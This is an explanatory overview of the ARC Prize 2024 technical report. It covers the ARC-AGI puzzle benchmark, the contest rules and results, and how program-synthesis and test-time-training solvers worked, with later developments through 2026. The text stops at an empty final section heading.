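# ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report (Chollet, Knoop, Kamradt and Landers)

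## The test, the rules and the 2024 results

*ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* describes a public competition in artificial intelligence (AI) and the programs that did best in it. François Chollet, Mike Knoop, Gregory Kamradt and Bryan Landers, who run the competition, wrote the paper. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2024 and revised it in January 2025.

Competitors wrote software to solve ARC-AGI-1, a set of small puzzles with coloured grids that Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but for five years AI systems solved only a minority of them. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, was added to the name in June 2024, when Chollet launched the prize with Knoop, an entrepreneur and head of AI at the software company Zapier. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning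 Challenge* (2024) complained about the rebranding.

The contest ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024, and the best score on its hidden test rose from 33% to 55.5% in that time. The main prize required 85%, and nobody won it. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 had all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the organisers' running table of scores.

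### Why the puzzles have to be new

For decades, researchers judged AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as playing chess or Go. Chollet (2019), in the paper that introduced the puzzles, objected that with enough practice games or hand-coded expert knowledge, developers can make a program play very well even if it can't learn a different board game. A high score is then better evidence of the developers' effort than of the program's ability to handle something new.

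Chollet proposed to measure the learning instead. On this definition a system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure depends on the system's priors (what it has from the start), its experience (what it has practised on) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test lies from that practice). The full formula carries several weights, but its core is a fraction:

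generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the tasks in the range and over the courses of training that bring the system to a required skill level. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice counts as more intelligent.

To measure intelligence in this sense, a tester has to control all of those quantities. ARC-AGI-1 requires only priors that people share from early life: objects persist, agents have goals, small collections have a number, and shapes can be symmetric or connected. It needs no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle provides only a few examples as experience. Nobody can practise on the puzzles that decide the official score, because they are secret and every puzzle has its own rule. The secrecy is meant to keep the puzzles from developers as much as from their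 programs. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the organisers warned that people who know the problems "risk encoding their intelligence into the solution".

*PotARCin* (2026), a later study of the same puzzles, explains that "acquiring a skill" has a narrow meaning here. The skill is the rule of one puzzle, and the experience is that puzzle's few examples. A solver can do well even if it cannot learn over weeks or carry what it learned from one puzzle to the next.

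### What a task looks like

Each puzzle, called a task, consists of a few demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid with its output grid, and the median task has three of them. The solver does not see the outputs for the test inputs. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, each holding one of ten values. People see these values as colours, and programs receive them as the digits 0 to 9.

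The solver has to find the rule that turns inputs into outputs, apply it to the test input and produce the entire output grid, with the right height and width. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. The 2024 competition allowed two attempts, down from three in Chollet's original rules.

Here is a small invented task, with 0 as the background:

```
     Pair 1               Pair 2               Test
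input    output      input    output      input    output
1 0 0    0 0 1       0 6 6    6 6 0       4 0 0    ? ? ?
0 2 0    0 2 0       0 0 6    6 0 0       4 5 0    ? ? ?
0 0 3    3 0 0       0 0 0    0 0 0       0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The rule is to mirror the grid left to right. This reverses the order of the cells in each row, so the test input 400/450/000 becomes 004/054/000.

Pair 1 alone does not settle the rule, because a clockwise quarter turn also takes 100/020/003 to 001/020/300. The first input is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and on any such grid a left-right mirroring and a clockwise quarter turn give the same result. The input of pair 2 lacks that symmetry. A quarter turn would make it 000/006/066, but the demonstration's output is 660/600/000, which rules out the quarter turn.

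A solver who had seen only pair 1 would have two candidate answers to the test, 004/054/000 for the mirror and 044/050/000 for the turn, and could submit both. Blind guessing would be hopeless, since even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways.

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four subsets:

| Subset | Tasks | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Everyone | Practice; the easier tasks |
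| Public evaluation set | 400 | Everyone | Practice and unofficial scores |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 | The organisers, and companies whose models have taken the test | Checking unofficial scores |
| Private evaluation set | 100 | The organisers | The official score |

The organisers created the semi-private set in mid-2024 to test commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so testing one means sending the tasks to those servers, and the organisers did not want to send out the private tasks.

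### The rules of the contest

A team that reached 85% on the private evaluation set would have won the $600,000 grand prize. Another $50,000 went to the teams with the five highest eligible scores, with no minimum score, and $75,000 went to the best papers.

Entries ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Each could run for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, on a virtual machine with a single P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2016. The machine had no internet connection, so competitors could not use the leading commercial models of the day, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they could use models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.

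These limits were the most common complaint on the first day, and ARC Prize (2024) responded the next day. Cutting the internet connection made cheating and leaks less likely. The cap on computing power followed from Chollet's definition of intelligence. The test is meant to measure efficiency, and a program that tries every possible rule on an enormous machine might solve the puzzles without being efficient. Hosting on Kaggle also imposed costs, so the organisers had to set a limit. That limit was already looser than in the previous contest, which gave entrants a weaker processor for five hours. The program that held the 2023 record had used all of that time.

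Winners also had to publish their code. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) set the deadline for this as 24 November, two weeks after the last entries. The organisers meant the condition to counter secretive research at the large companies. They promised that if somebody beat the test in private, they would keep the prize open until somebody else reproduced the result in public.

A second, public leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, let people try commercial models but paid no prizes. Entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on running models, compared with roughly $10 worth of computing on Kaggle. They reported a score on the public evaluation set, and the organisers checked it by rerunning the program on the semi-private set. This check was necessary because solutions to the public tasks are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and many language models have been trained on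 GitHub's contents.

### What the competitors scored

Progress before 2024 had been slow. The winner of the first contest, which Kaggle hosted in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes, scored 20% on the private evaluation set. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes, and by the end of 2023 the record was 33% (34% in some of the organisers' accounts). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the growth of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Developers had scaled these up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but this had brought little progress on the puzzles.

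In 2024, by the count that ARC Prize (2024) gave with the results, 1,430 teams made 17,789 entries. These were the best official scores:

| Team | Private evaluation set | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | None: code not published |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

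MindsAI came first with a record 55.5% but won no prize money because it kept its code closed. The second-placed team scored 53.5%, the best result that outsiders can inspect and run for themselves. The gap between second and third place is much larger. Both of the top teams trained a language model further on each task's demonstration pairs before it answered. The organisers later conceded that a prize for open code suits well-funded startups badly, and said they would redesign the leaderboards for 2025.

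The public leaderboard looked like this at the end of the contest:

| Entry | Semi-private evaluation set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| Akyürek's team | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |
| o1-preview, direct prompting | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 5% | 9% |
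| Gemini 1.5, direct prompting | 4.5% | 8% |

"Direct prompting" means that the organisers gave the model the task and took its answer, with little further help. The scores in those four rows are much lower than in the three above them, although two of the three entries used models that also appear in the four rows. Berman, a startup founder, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and improve candidate programs, as ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes, and reached 53.6%, while the model alone scored 14%. Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got 43% using GPT-4o, which scored 5% alone. Researchers at MIT and Cornell jointly produced the entry under Akyürek's name, which the organisers' website lists as "MARA(BARC) + MIT".

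The organisers were surprised that the top scores on the two leaderboards were so close, at 55.5% and 53.6%, when one allowed about a thousand times the budget of the other. This suggests that method counted for more than money, but the comparison is loose because the two scores come from different sets of 100 tasks. Nearly every entry on the second leaderboard also scored lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, so percentages from different subsets are not directly comparable.

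In December 2024, OpenAI let the organisers test a preview of o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize (2024) added its score of 75.7% on the semi-private set to the year's results. Chollet and colleagues estimated the cost at $200 per task. With far more computing, at an estimated $20,000 per task, the same preview scored 88%. This was above the contest's 85% mark, but the test used a different set of tasks and was far outside the contest's rules.

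### How well people do

At the launch, the organisers presented the 85% target as the average human score on the public evaluation set. They withdrew the claim a day later because the published studies had tested people only on the easier training tasks. They called the target "somewhat arbitrary" and said they had considered figures as high as 95 to 100%. They kept it when the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed it there, based on the results of 4 December 2026.

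The only human scores on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks come from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. Their scores show that the tasks are solvable, but two testers are too few to show reliably how people in general would do. Chollet and colleagues later listed the lack of a proper human baseline among the test's faults.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment on the public tasks, described in *H-ARC*, with 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Those who worked on the public evaluation set got five random tasks each, with three attempts per task and no time limit. On average they solved 47.8% of the tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. But at least one of the ten or so people who tried each task solved it in 98.8% of cases.

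The averages probably understate what an attentive person can do. A third of the participants on this set solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter left before the end. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the two-attempt average would have been 52.4% if those people had failed all their remaining tasks and 65.4% if they had solved them all.

Estimates of how long a task takes people differ even more. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the test, gives an average of about 30 seconds. LeGris and colleagues measured 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the public evaluation set, including the time to fill in the output grid by hand.

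The gap between the 2024 programs and people therefore depends on which people are used for comparison. MindsAI's program, the best of 2024, scored 55.5%, less than five points below the average crowd worker under the same two-attempt rule. The real difference may have been smaller, since the organisers suspect that the private tasks are harder than the public ones the crowd workers saw. But the program scored only a little more than half as high as the two testers who took the private set itself.

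## Solving a task by finding a program

The rule of the mirror task fits in one line of code, and Chollet holds that the rules of the other ARC-AGI-1 tasks can also be written as simple programs. A solver can therefore look for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then run it on the test input. Computer scientists call this program synthesis. The organisers also call it induction, because it goes from examples to a general rule.

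According to the technical report, Chollet suggested this approach when he released the puzzles in 2019 and set it out in a talk in November 2020. He proposed searching through possible programs, with a deep learning model (a large neural network) guiding the search. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that the two techniques have opposite weaknesses. Training a neural network uses computing power efficiently, because every error shows which way to adjust the weights, but it needs a great many examples. Program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but it has no such signal and has to try one candidate after another.

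The number of candidate programs grows very fast with program length, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for grid puzzles, has 50 operations such as "mirror" or "quarter turn", and a program is a chain of them, there are 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6.25 million programs of length four and about 15.6 billion of length six. A computer that tests a million programs per second needs about six seconds to test every program of length four, but more than four hours for length six. The 2024 contest allowed about seven minutes per task. The four kinds of program synthesis that the organisers describe are different ways to deal with this growth.

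### Trying every program

The simplest method tries every program in a DSL, usually the shortest first. On the mirror task it soon reaches "mirror" and "quarter turn", only one of which fits pair 2. If the search continues, it will also find "half turn, then flip top to bottom", which has the same effect as "mirror", so testing it wastes a little time.

The winner of the 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, used this approach. According to *Formal Fields* (2020), icecuber designed a DSL and wrote a search that built programs four instructions long in it. Most progress over the next four years came from better DSLs, notably one by Michael Hodel. A good DSL shortens the search because a single operation, such as "find the largest object", can replace several steps in every program that needs it. But the designer has to guess which operations the hidden tasks will need.

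The best single entry of this kind, by Agnis Liukis (alijs), scored 40% in 2024. Later solvers without a language model have not made the method competitive. One that evolves symbolic rules, described in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (27.5%) with up to 64 minutes for each.

### Having a language model write Python

A language model that has read a lot of code can propose whole programs in an ordinary programming language, and nobody has to design a DSL. The organisers' main example is the method that Greenblatt (2024) described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*:

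1. The prompt shows GPT-4o the task as images and as text. GPT-4o was bad at reading grids from images, so the text lists where each colour occurs, groups touching cells into shapes and marks which cells change. A few worked examples, which Greenblatt wrote by hand, bring the prompt to about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words).
2. GPT-4o reasons step by step about the rule and about how to code it, then writes a Python function.
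3. It does this about 5,000 times per task, using several versions of the prompt.
4. A Python interpreter runs every function on the demonstration inputs. The functions that reproduce all the outputs survive.
5. The survivors run on the test input, and the most common output grids become the answers.

On the mirror task, GPT-4o might write both of these:

```
def mirror(grid):
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]

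def quarter_turn(grid):
    return [list(col) for col in zip(*grid[::-1])]
```

The interpreter runs both programs on the pairs and keeps only the first. This check is exact and takes almost no compute. Most of the compute goes into writing the programs.

Greenblatt tested the method on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set. With the best version of the prompt, it solved 30% of them using 1,024 programs per task and 34% using 2,048. Combining all versions of the prompt, with about 5,000 programs per task, raised this to 37%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 37% with the first, plainest prompt would have taken about 43,000 programs per task, more than eight times as many.

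### Guiding a search inside a DSL

A language model can also guide a search through programs in a DSL instead of writing the whole program. Simon Ouellette used this approach in an entry to the 2024 paper prize. On the mirror task, such a model would use the example pairs to rank the flips and turns above operations like "recolour" or "count objects".

If the model narrows 50 operations down to five plausible ones at each step, the number of possible six-step programs falls from 15.6 billion to 15,625. But if the right operation is not among the five at even one step, the search cannot find the program.

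ARC Prize expected more from using a specialist neural network to make each branching decision in the search, a related idea that nobody had yet tried on the puzzles. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, works similarly.

### Repairing programs that almost work

The last of the four methods starts from programs that fail. The quarter turn, for example, gets all of pair 1 right but only three of the nine cells in pair 2. A model given the wrong output next to the correct one may produce a program that mirrors the grid.

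Greenblatt added this repair step before the final vote. For each task that still had few working programs, the software picked the 12 programs whose outputs came closest to the correct grids. It showed GPT-4o what each program had produced and where the output was wrong, and GPT-4o made about 3,000 repair attempts, mostly on the closest candidates. This solved about a fifth of the tasks that sampling had missed and raised the score from 37% to 50%. Sampling alone would have needed about 100,000 programs per task to reach the same score.

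The 50% score was based on three attempts per task and has a standard error of five points. With the contest's two attempts, the score was 48%. For the public leaderboard, Greenblatt ran a smaller version, which used 2,048 programs per task according to *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). The 43% on the semi-private set came from that run. In a comment under the post, Greenblatt said the project cost around $40,000 in OpenAI fees for six days of work, including a good deal of inefficient trial and error.

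Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions and repair them over several generations, a procedure he compares to biological evolution in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. Claude first wrote up to 250 functions for a task. The software ranked them by how many demonstration pairs they got completely right, then by how many cells they got right in the remaining pairs. Claude then revised the best ones, called "parents", and the cycle ran for up to four generations or until a function reproduced every pair. In all, Claude wrote up to 500 functions per task, from 31 different prompts. The two answers came from the two best functions that gave different test outputs.

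This kind of selection can get stuck. If 30 functions solve pairs 1 and 2 and one other solves only pair 3, picking the top ten discards the only function that solves pair 3. Berman therefore ran a second track that put several parent functions into one prompt, including at least one that did well on each pair.

This method earned the 53.6% on the public leaderboard, where the budget was $20 for each of 500 tasks. It is hard to say how much evolution contributed, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better at these puzzles than GPT-4o. Berman tested the effect of evolution on 60 training tasks, with 200 functions per task. Four generations of 50 functions solved 45 tasks and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

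### What 85% would have cost

If the score rises with the number of programs, a method like Greenblatt's might have won the grand prize with enough of them. ARC Prize estimated that such a method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

The figures in Greenblatt's post are enough to redo this sum. Sampling with the best prompt solved 34% of tasks at 2,048 programs, and each doubling added about three percentage points. Repair then solved a fifth of what was left. If sampling solves a share *p* of the tasks, the total is

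*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

A total of 85% requires *p* to be 81.25%. That is 47.25 points above 34%, or 15.75 doublings. Doubling 2,048 that many times gives about 113 million, so the organisers' estimate follows from Greenblatt's numbers.

The estimate is still fragile. It drops to about 24 million at 3.5 points per doubling and rises to about a billion at 2.5. It also requires the straight-line trend to hold for almost sixteen more doublings, and Greenblatt expected it to break down in fewer than ten.

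The organisers estimate that solving 100 tasks this way would take a "multi-million dollar compute budget", which looks low. If Greenblatt's leaderboard run spent its full $10,000 on 2,048 programs for each of 500 tasks, each program cost about one cent. At that rate, 100 million programs for each of 100 tasks would cost $100 million. A few million dollars would be enough only if programs were much cheaper.

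ARC Prize concluded from this that any method that searches can score higher if it searches longer, so its score depends on its compute budget. A report of the 34% score for Greenblatt's method, for example, should also state that it used 2,048 programs per task and no repair. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost per task.

Results on ARC-AGI-2 can differ widely in cost. ARC Prize published the figures for the 2025 contest winner and Claude Opus 4.5. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported those for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and for Land's own solver, which searches among many candidate answers. The cheapest entry is AlexNot, a program search without a neural network, which Case and Danger presented in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

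| System | Score | Subset of ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| 2025 contest winner | 24% | Private | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Semi-private | $15.72 |
| Land's solver | 72.9% | Semi-private | $38.99 |

The organisers had backed deep learning as a way to guide the search, but the 2024 report concedes that guided search did not clearly beat brute force, since both scored around 40% "with comparable compute budgets". Guided search appears to compare less favourably on the leaderboards, where the brute-force entry by alijs came close to Greenblatt's score with about a thousandth of the budget.

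Berman's 53.6% is a clearer win, though it had the same large allowance. The organisers classed the entry as a mix of program synthesis and direct prediction of the output grid, but Berman's own post describes only Python functions.

### Whether the model learns anything

Greenblatt's result also started an argument about what language models do when given a new task. Chollet had told Patel that training fixes an ordinary language model's weights, and that afterwards it can only fetch programs it has memorised. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. He argued that if they could put together even simple new programs, they should be able to solve the ARC puzzles.

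Greenblatt answered that at least one of these three claims has to be false:

1. Solving half of the tasks takes at least a little learning on each task.
2. Picking a winner from about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while they are answering.

Greenblatt rejected the third claim. He argued that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o's proposals must already be close to the right program. On this view, the model learns something from the demonstration pairs in its prompt, though much less well than a person would.

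A commenter under the post quoted Chollet as responding that generating many programs, running them and keeping those that work is program synthesis, in which the language model points the search to the right area. This amounts to rejecting the second claim, because the search itself does the adapting. In the talk with Knoop in October 2024, Chollet still maintained that language models fetch memorised programs.

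Greenblatt and Chollet agree that the model makes informed guesses and that the interpreter separates those that work from those that don't. Greenblatt counts an informed guess as a small act of learning, while Chollet counts it as a lookup with the demonstration pairs as the query, though he had conceded to Patel that language models generalise to some degree. Neither description can be confirmed from a score alone. Greenblatt's program did as well on the unpublished semi-private tasks as on the public ones, so GPT-4o was probably not reproducing memorised solutions from GitHub, but it may still have been recombining familiar pieces of code.

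### The forecast for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 ARC Prize predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program synthesis and "closely related test-time search techniques" within 12 to 24 months, and the 24 months are now up.

Among specialised puzzle solvers the approach spread quickly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year. They mean a loop that improves a program for one task step by step, as Berman's had done. Three of the 2025 systems took it in different directions:

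- Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, evolved instructions in English instead of Python functions. English can express rules that are tedious to code, but a language model has to carry them out, so the check against the demonstration pairs is no longer exact.
- A programmer named Pang, who publishes code as ctpang, kept a growing library of programs, so that ideas from solved tasks could help with harder ones.
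- SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trained a language model on the records of its own searches. It reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 with open models and no hand-made DSL, according to ARC Prize.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 for Berman's new system, which used the model Grok-4, and 77.1% for Pang's, at about $2.56 per task. Both cost far less than the computing for 100 million programs would. Stronger models wrote better candidate programs, so the solvers needed less search.

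By late 2026 the method also worked on contest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on a task separately, each writing and testing its own programs. A separate refiner inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It ran without internet access on four L4 graphics processors within twelve hours, using an open language model with 176 billion parameters that Frieder had to prune and compress heavily. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single one.

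Whether the forecast was right about frontier models depends on what counts as search. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers, as o3 does. Knoop and Chollet described this as searching and backtracking over possible chains of thought, and pointed out that o1's accuracy rises with computing time along the same kind of curve as Greenblatt's. If that is program search, the forecast was right about the reasoning models that followed. But this is the organisers' interpretation. OpenAI had published little about how o1 works, and no interpreter runs a chain of thought on the demonstration pairs and rejects it when it fails.

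On a stricter reading, a system has to write programs and run them. Frontier models can do this when given the tools, and it helps them, but by 2026 they could solve most of the puzzles without it. In a comparison by the AI company Symbolica (2026) on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.03% with chain of thought alone and 85.28% as a group of agents that could run code. Imbue (2026), another AI company, evolved programs much as Berman had done in 2024 and multiplied the score of the open model Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same method reached 95%.

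## Solving a task by training on it, and combining both methods

A solver can also predict the output grid directly, cell by cell, without writing a program. The organisers call this transduction. The solver then has no program to run on the demonstration pairs, so it cannot check its answer the way Greenblatt checked programs with an interpreter. But it can use the pairs for test-time training, in which it adjusts a model's weights on one task's demonstration pairs, predicts the test output, and restores the original weights before the next task.

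MindsAI brought the technique to ARC-AGI-1 and won the 2023 contest with an early version. The two highest-scoring teams of 2024 relied on it.

### From general practice to a single task

The model first needs training on similar puzzles. One source is Michael Hodel's Re-ARC, which has a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks. The generators can produce any number of new pairs, but only for the same 400 rules.

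Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, also made new rules. They wrote Python programs for 160 training tasks. Each program contains an English description, a function that carries out the rule and a function that generates suitable random inputs. GPT-4 mixed and varied the descriptions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote code for the new descriptions. Running that code produced 200,000 puzzles. Puzzles from earlier experiments and from Re-ARC brought the total to 400,000.

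That is a lot of training for a test of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues argue that their real training data are the 160 hand-written programs, because software generated the rest from them. This is only partly convincing, since the mixing also relied on GPT-4's extensive knowledge.

When the solver meets a new task, it turns the demonstration pairs into exercises. It hides the output of one pair and treats that pair as a test with a known answer. The mirror task from the first section gives two exercises:

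- Pair 1 is the demonstration and pair 2 the test. A model that takes the rule for a clockwise quarter turn predicts 000/006/066. The correct output is 660/600/000, so training pushes the weights away from that rule.
- Pair 2 is the demonstration and pair 1 the test. Pair 2 alone also fits an anticlockwise quarter turn, which would turn pair 1 into 003/020/100. The correct output is 001/020/300, so this rule loses ground too.

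Two exercises are too few, so the solver makes variants by turning, reflecting and recolouring the grids, which is called data augmentation. It has to make the same change to the input and the output, because turning only the input would add an unwanted turn to the rule. Recolouring every 6 as an 8 leaves the mirror rule as it was, but a quarter turn changes it. After a clockwise quarter turn, pair 2 has the input 000/006/066 and the output 066/006/000, so the rule becomes to flip the grid top to bottom.

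Next comes the training itself. MindsAI updated all of the model's weights, while most other teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 32, *B* and *A* together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

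Finally, the trained model solves several variants of the test input. In the mirror task, turning the test input clockwise gives 044/050/000. Flipping that gives 000/050/044, and turning it back gives 004/054/000, the same answer as in the original view. A wrong rule is less likely to give the same grid in every view, so agreement between views helps the solver choose its two attempts.

### The ARChitects

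*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the method of their team, the ARChitects. They used an open model with 8 billion parameters and cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, so that each cell is one token and neighbouring digits never merge. For the version in the paper, they trained the model only on Re-ARC to avoid puzzles that might resemble the evaluation tasks. Li and colleagues say the contest entry also benefited from their synthetic puzzles.

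The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each choice. A depth-first search multiplies these probabilities and abandons a partial grid once the product falls below 9%. The search runs on 16 transformed views of the task. Because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, at most 11 grids per view can meet the 9% threshold.

The same model then scores every surviving grid in 16 newly transformed views and multiplies the 16 probabilities. Multiplying favours grids that are plausible in every view. Suppose there are only two views, and the model gives the mirror answer 0.4 in both but the quarter-turn answer 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other. Both answers average 0.4, but their products are 0.16 and 0.12, so the mirror answer ranks higher.

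Franzen and colleagues measured what each step added on the 400 public evaluation tasks:

| Method | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on Re-ARC only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + choice by product of probabilities | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 points, and better ways to generate and choose candidates added 27. The correct grid was among the candidates for 76% of the tasks, and when it was, the final choice rarely missed it. The whole procedure cost about two cents per task. The contest entry scored much lower on hidden tasks, getting 53.5% on the private set and 56% on the semi-private set.

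### Akyürek's team and MindsAI

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested which parts of the recipe matter. They ran a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 public evaluation tasks, with up to 250 exercises per task, and test-time training raised its score about sixfold. They then changed one part at a time:

- Without turned, reflected and recoloured variants, it solved 16 fewer tasks, a drop of 55%.
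- When each exercise was a bare input and output, without other pairs as demonstrations, it solved 11 fewer (38%).
- With one LoRA addition for all tasks instead of one per task, it solved 7 fewer (24%).

The software chose its answers by picking the three most frequent grids within each kind of transformation, then holding a second vote among those. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public evaluation set. The same procedure reached 53% when applied to the model that Li and colleagues had trained on their synthetic puzzles.

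After the contest, MindsAI published its own account, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025), which reports scores on the private evaluation set. The model with full training on puzzles scored 5% on its own, 13% with voting across transformed views, and 39% when test-time training was added to voting. A larger model with about a tenth of the puzzle data scored 10% on its own and 18% with voting, but only 26% with test-time training added. With test-time training, the amount of training on puzzles apparently mattered more than model size. Cole and Osman give the team's best 2024 score as 58%, while the official results list 55.5%.

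### How much of this is learning

ARC Prize argued that a model must adapt to each task, and supported this by claiming that no transduction by a model with fixed weights scores above 11%. That figure is too low, whichever of the two test sets it refers to. On the semi-private set, directly prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in ARC Prize's own results table. On the private set, a fixed model by Li and colleagues scored 18%, as did the larger MindsAI model with voting. Still, all of these scores are far below those of the teams that used test-time training.

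It is harder to tell whether the training teaches a model a new rule or only brings out something it already knows. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tried to separate the two. The models practised on 14 kinds of simple puzzle, such as "flip left to right" and "shift right by one column", then faced seven that combined the same operations in new ways. For test-time training, Ouellette used the method of Guillermo Barbadillo, who won second prize in the 2024 contest, and removed its advantages one by one:

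| Pretrained weights | Full augmentation | Test-time training | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

A guided program search solved 80% of the tasks. Its neural network proposes one operation, takes the resulting grid as input, then proposes the next. Ouellette concluded that test-time training mostly draws out knowledge the model already has, and found no sign that the model reliably learns new structures this way.

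Augmentation can hide this by adding the tested rule to the practice puzzles. None of the original practice puzzles shifted cells to the left, but a half turn changes "shift right" into "shift left", much as the quarter turn changed the mirror rule into a flip. Full augmentation therefore raised success on the "shift left" puzzle from 0% to 90%.

Program search did better than test-time training only when test-time training ran without pretrained weights and some of its augmentations. With both restored, test-time training scored 90% and program search 80%. The experiment also covered just seven kinds of puzzle, all of which the search's DSL could express. On the real ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, the search solved only 1.5%, largely because the DSL could not yet describe objects.

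CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is evidence that a network can learn a good deal from one puzzle. It starts each task with random weights and trains on that task alone, so its only prior knowledge is what Liao and Gu built into its structure. It looks for the network that describes the grids in the fewest bits, on the principle that a rule is a short description of its examples. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with 76,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the ARChitects' model. But it takes about 20 minutes per task, and pretrained models scored far higher.

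Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) also works without a pretrained language model. It stores a draft answer and working notes as lists of numbers and revises them in up to 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) mentions criticism that TRM relies heavily on search. It also lists GPT-5.5 at 95%, so small networks can attempt the puzzles with little compute but still score lower than large ones.

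### Whether the two methods solve different tasks

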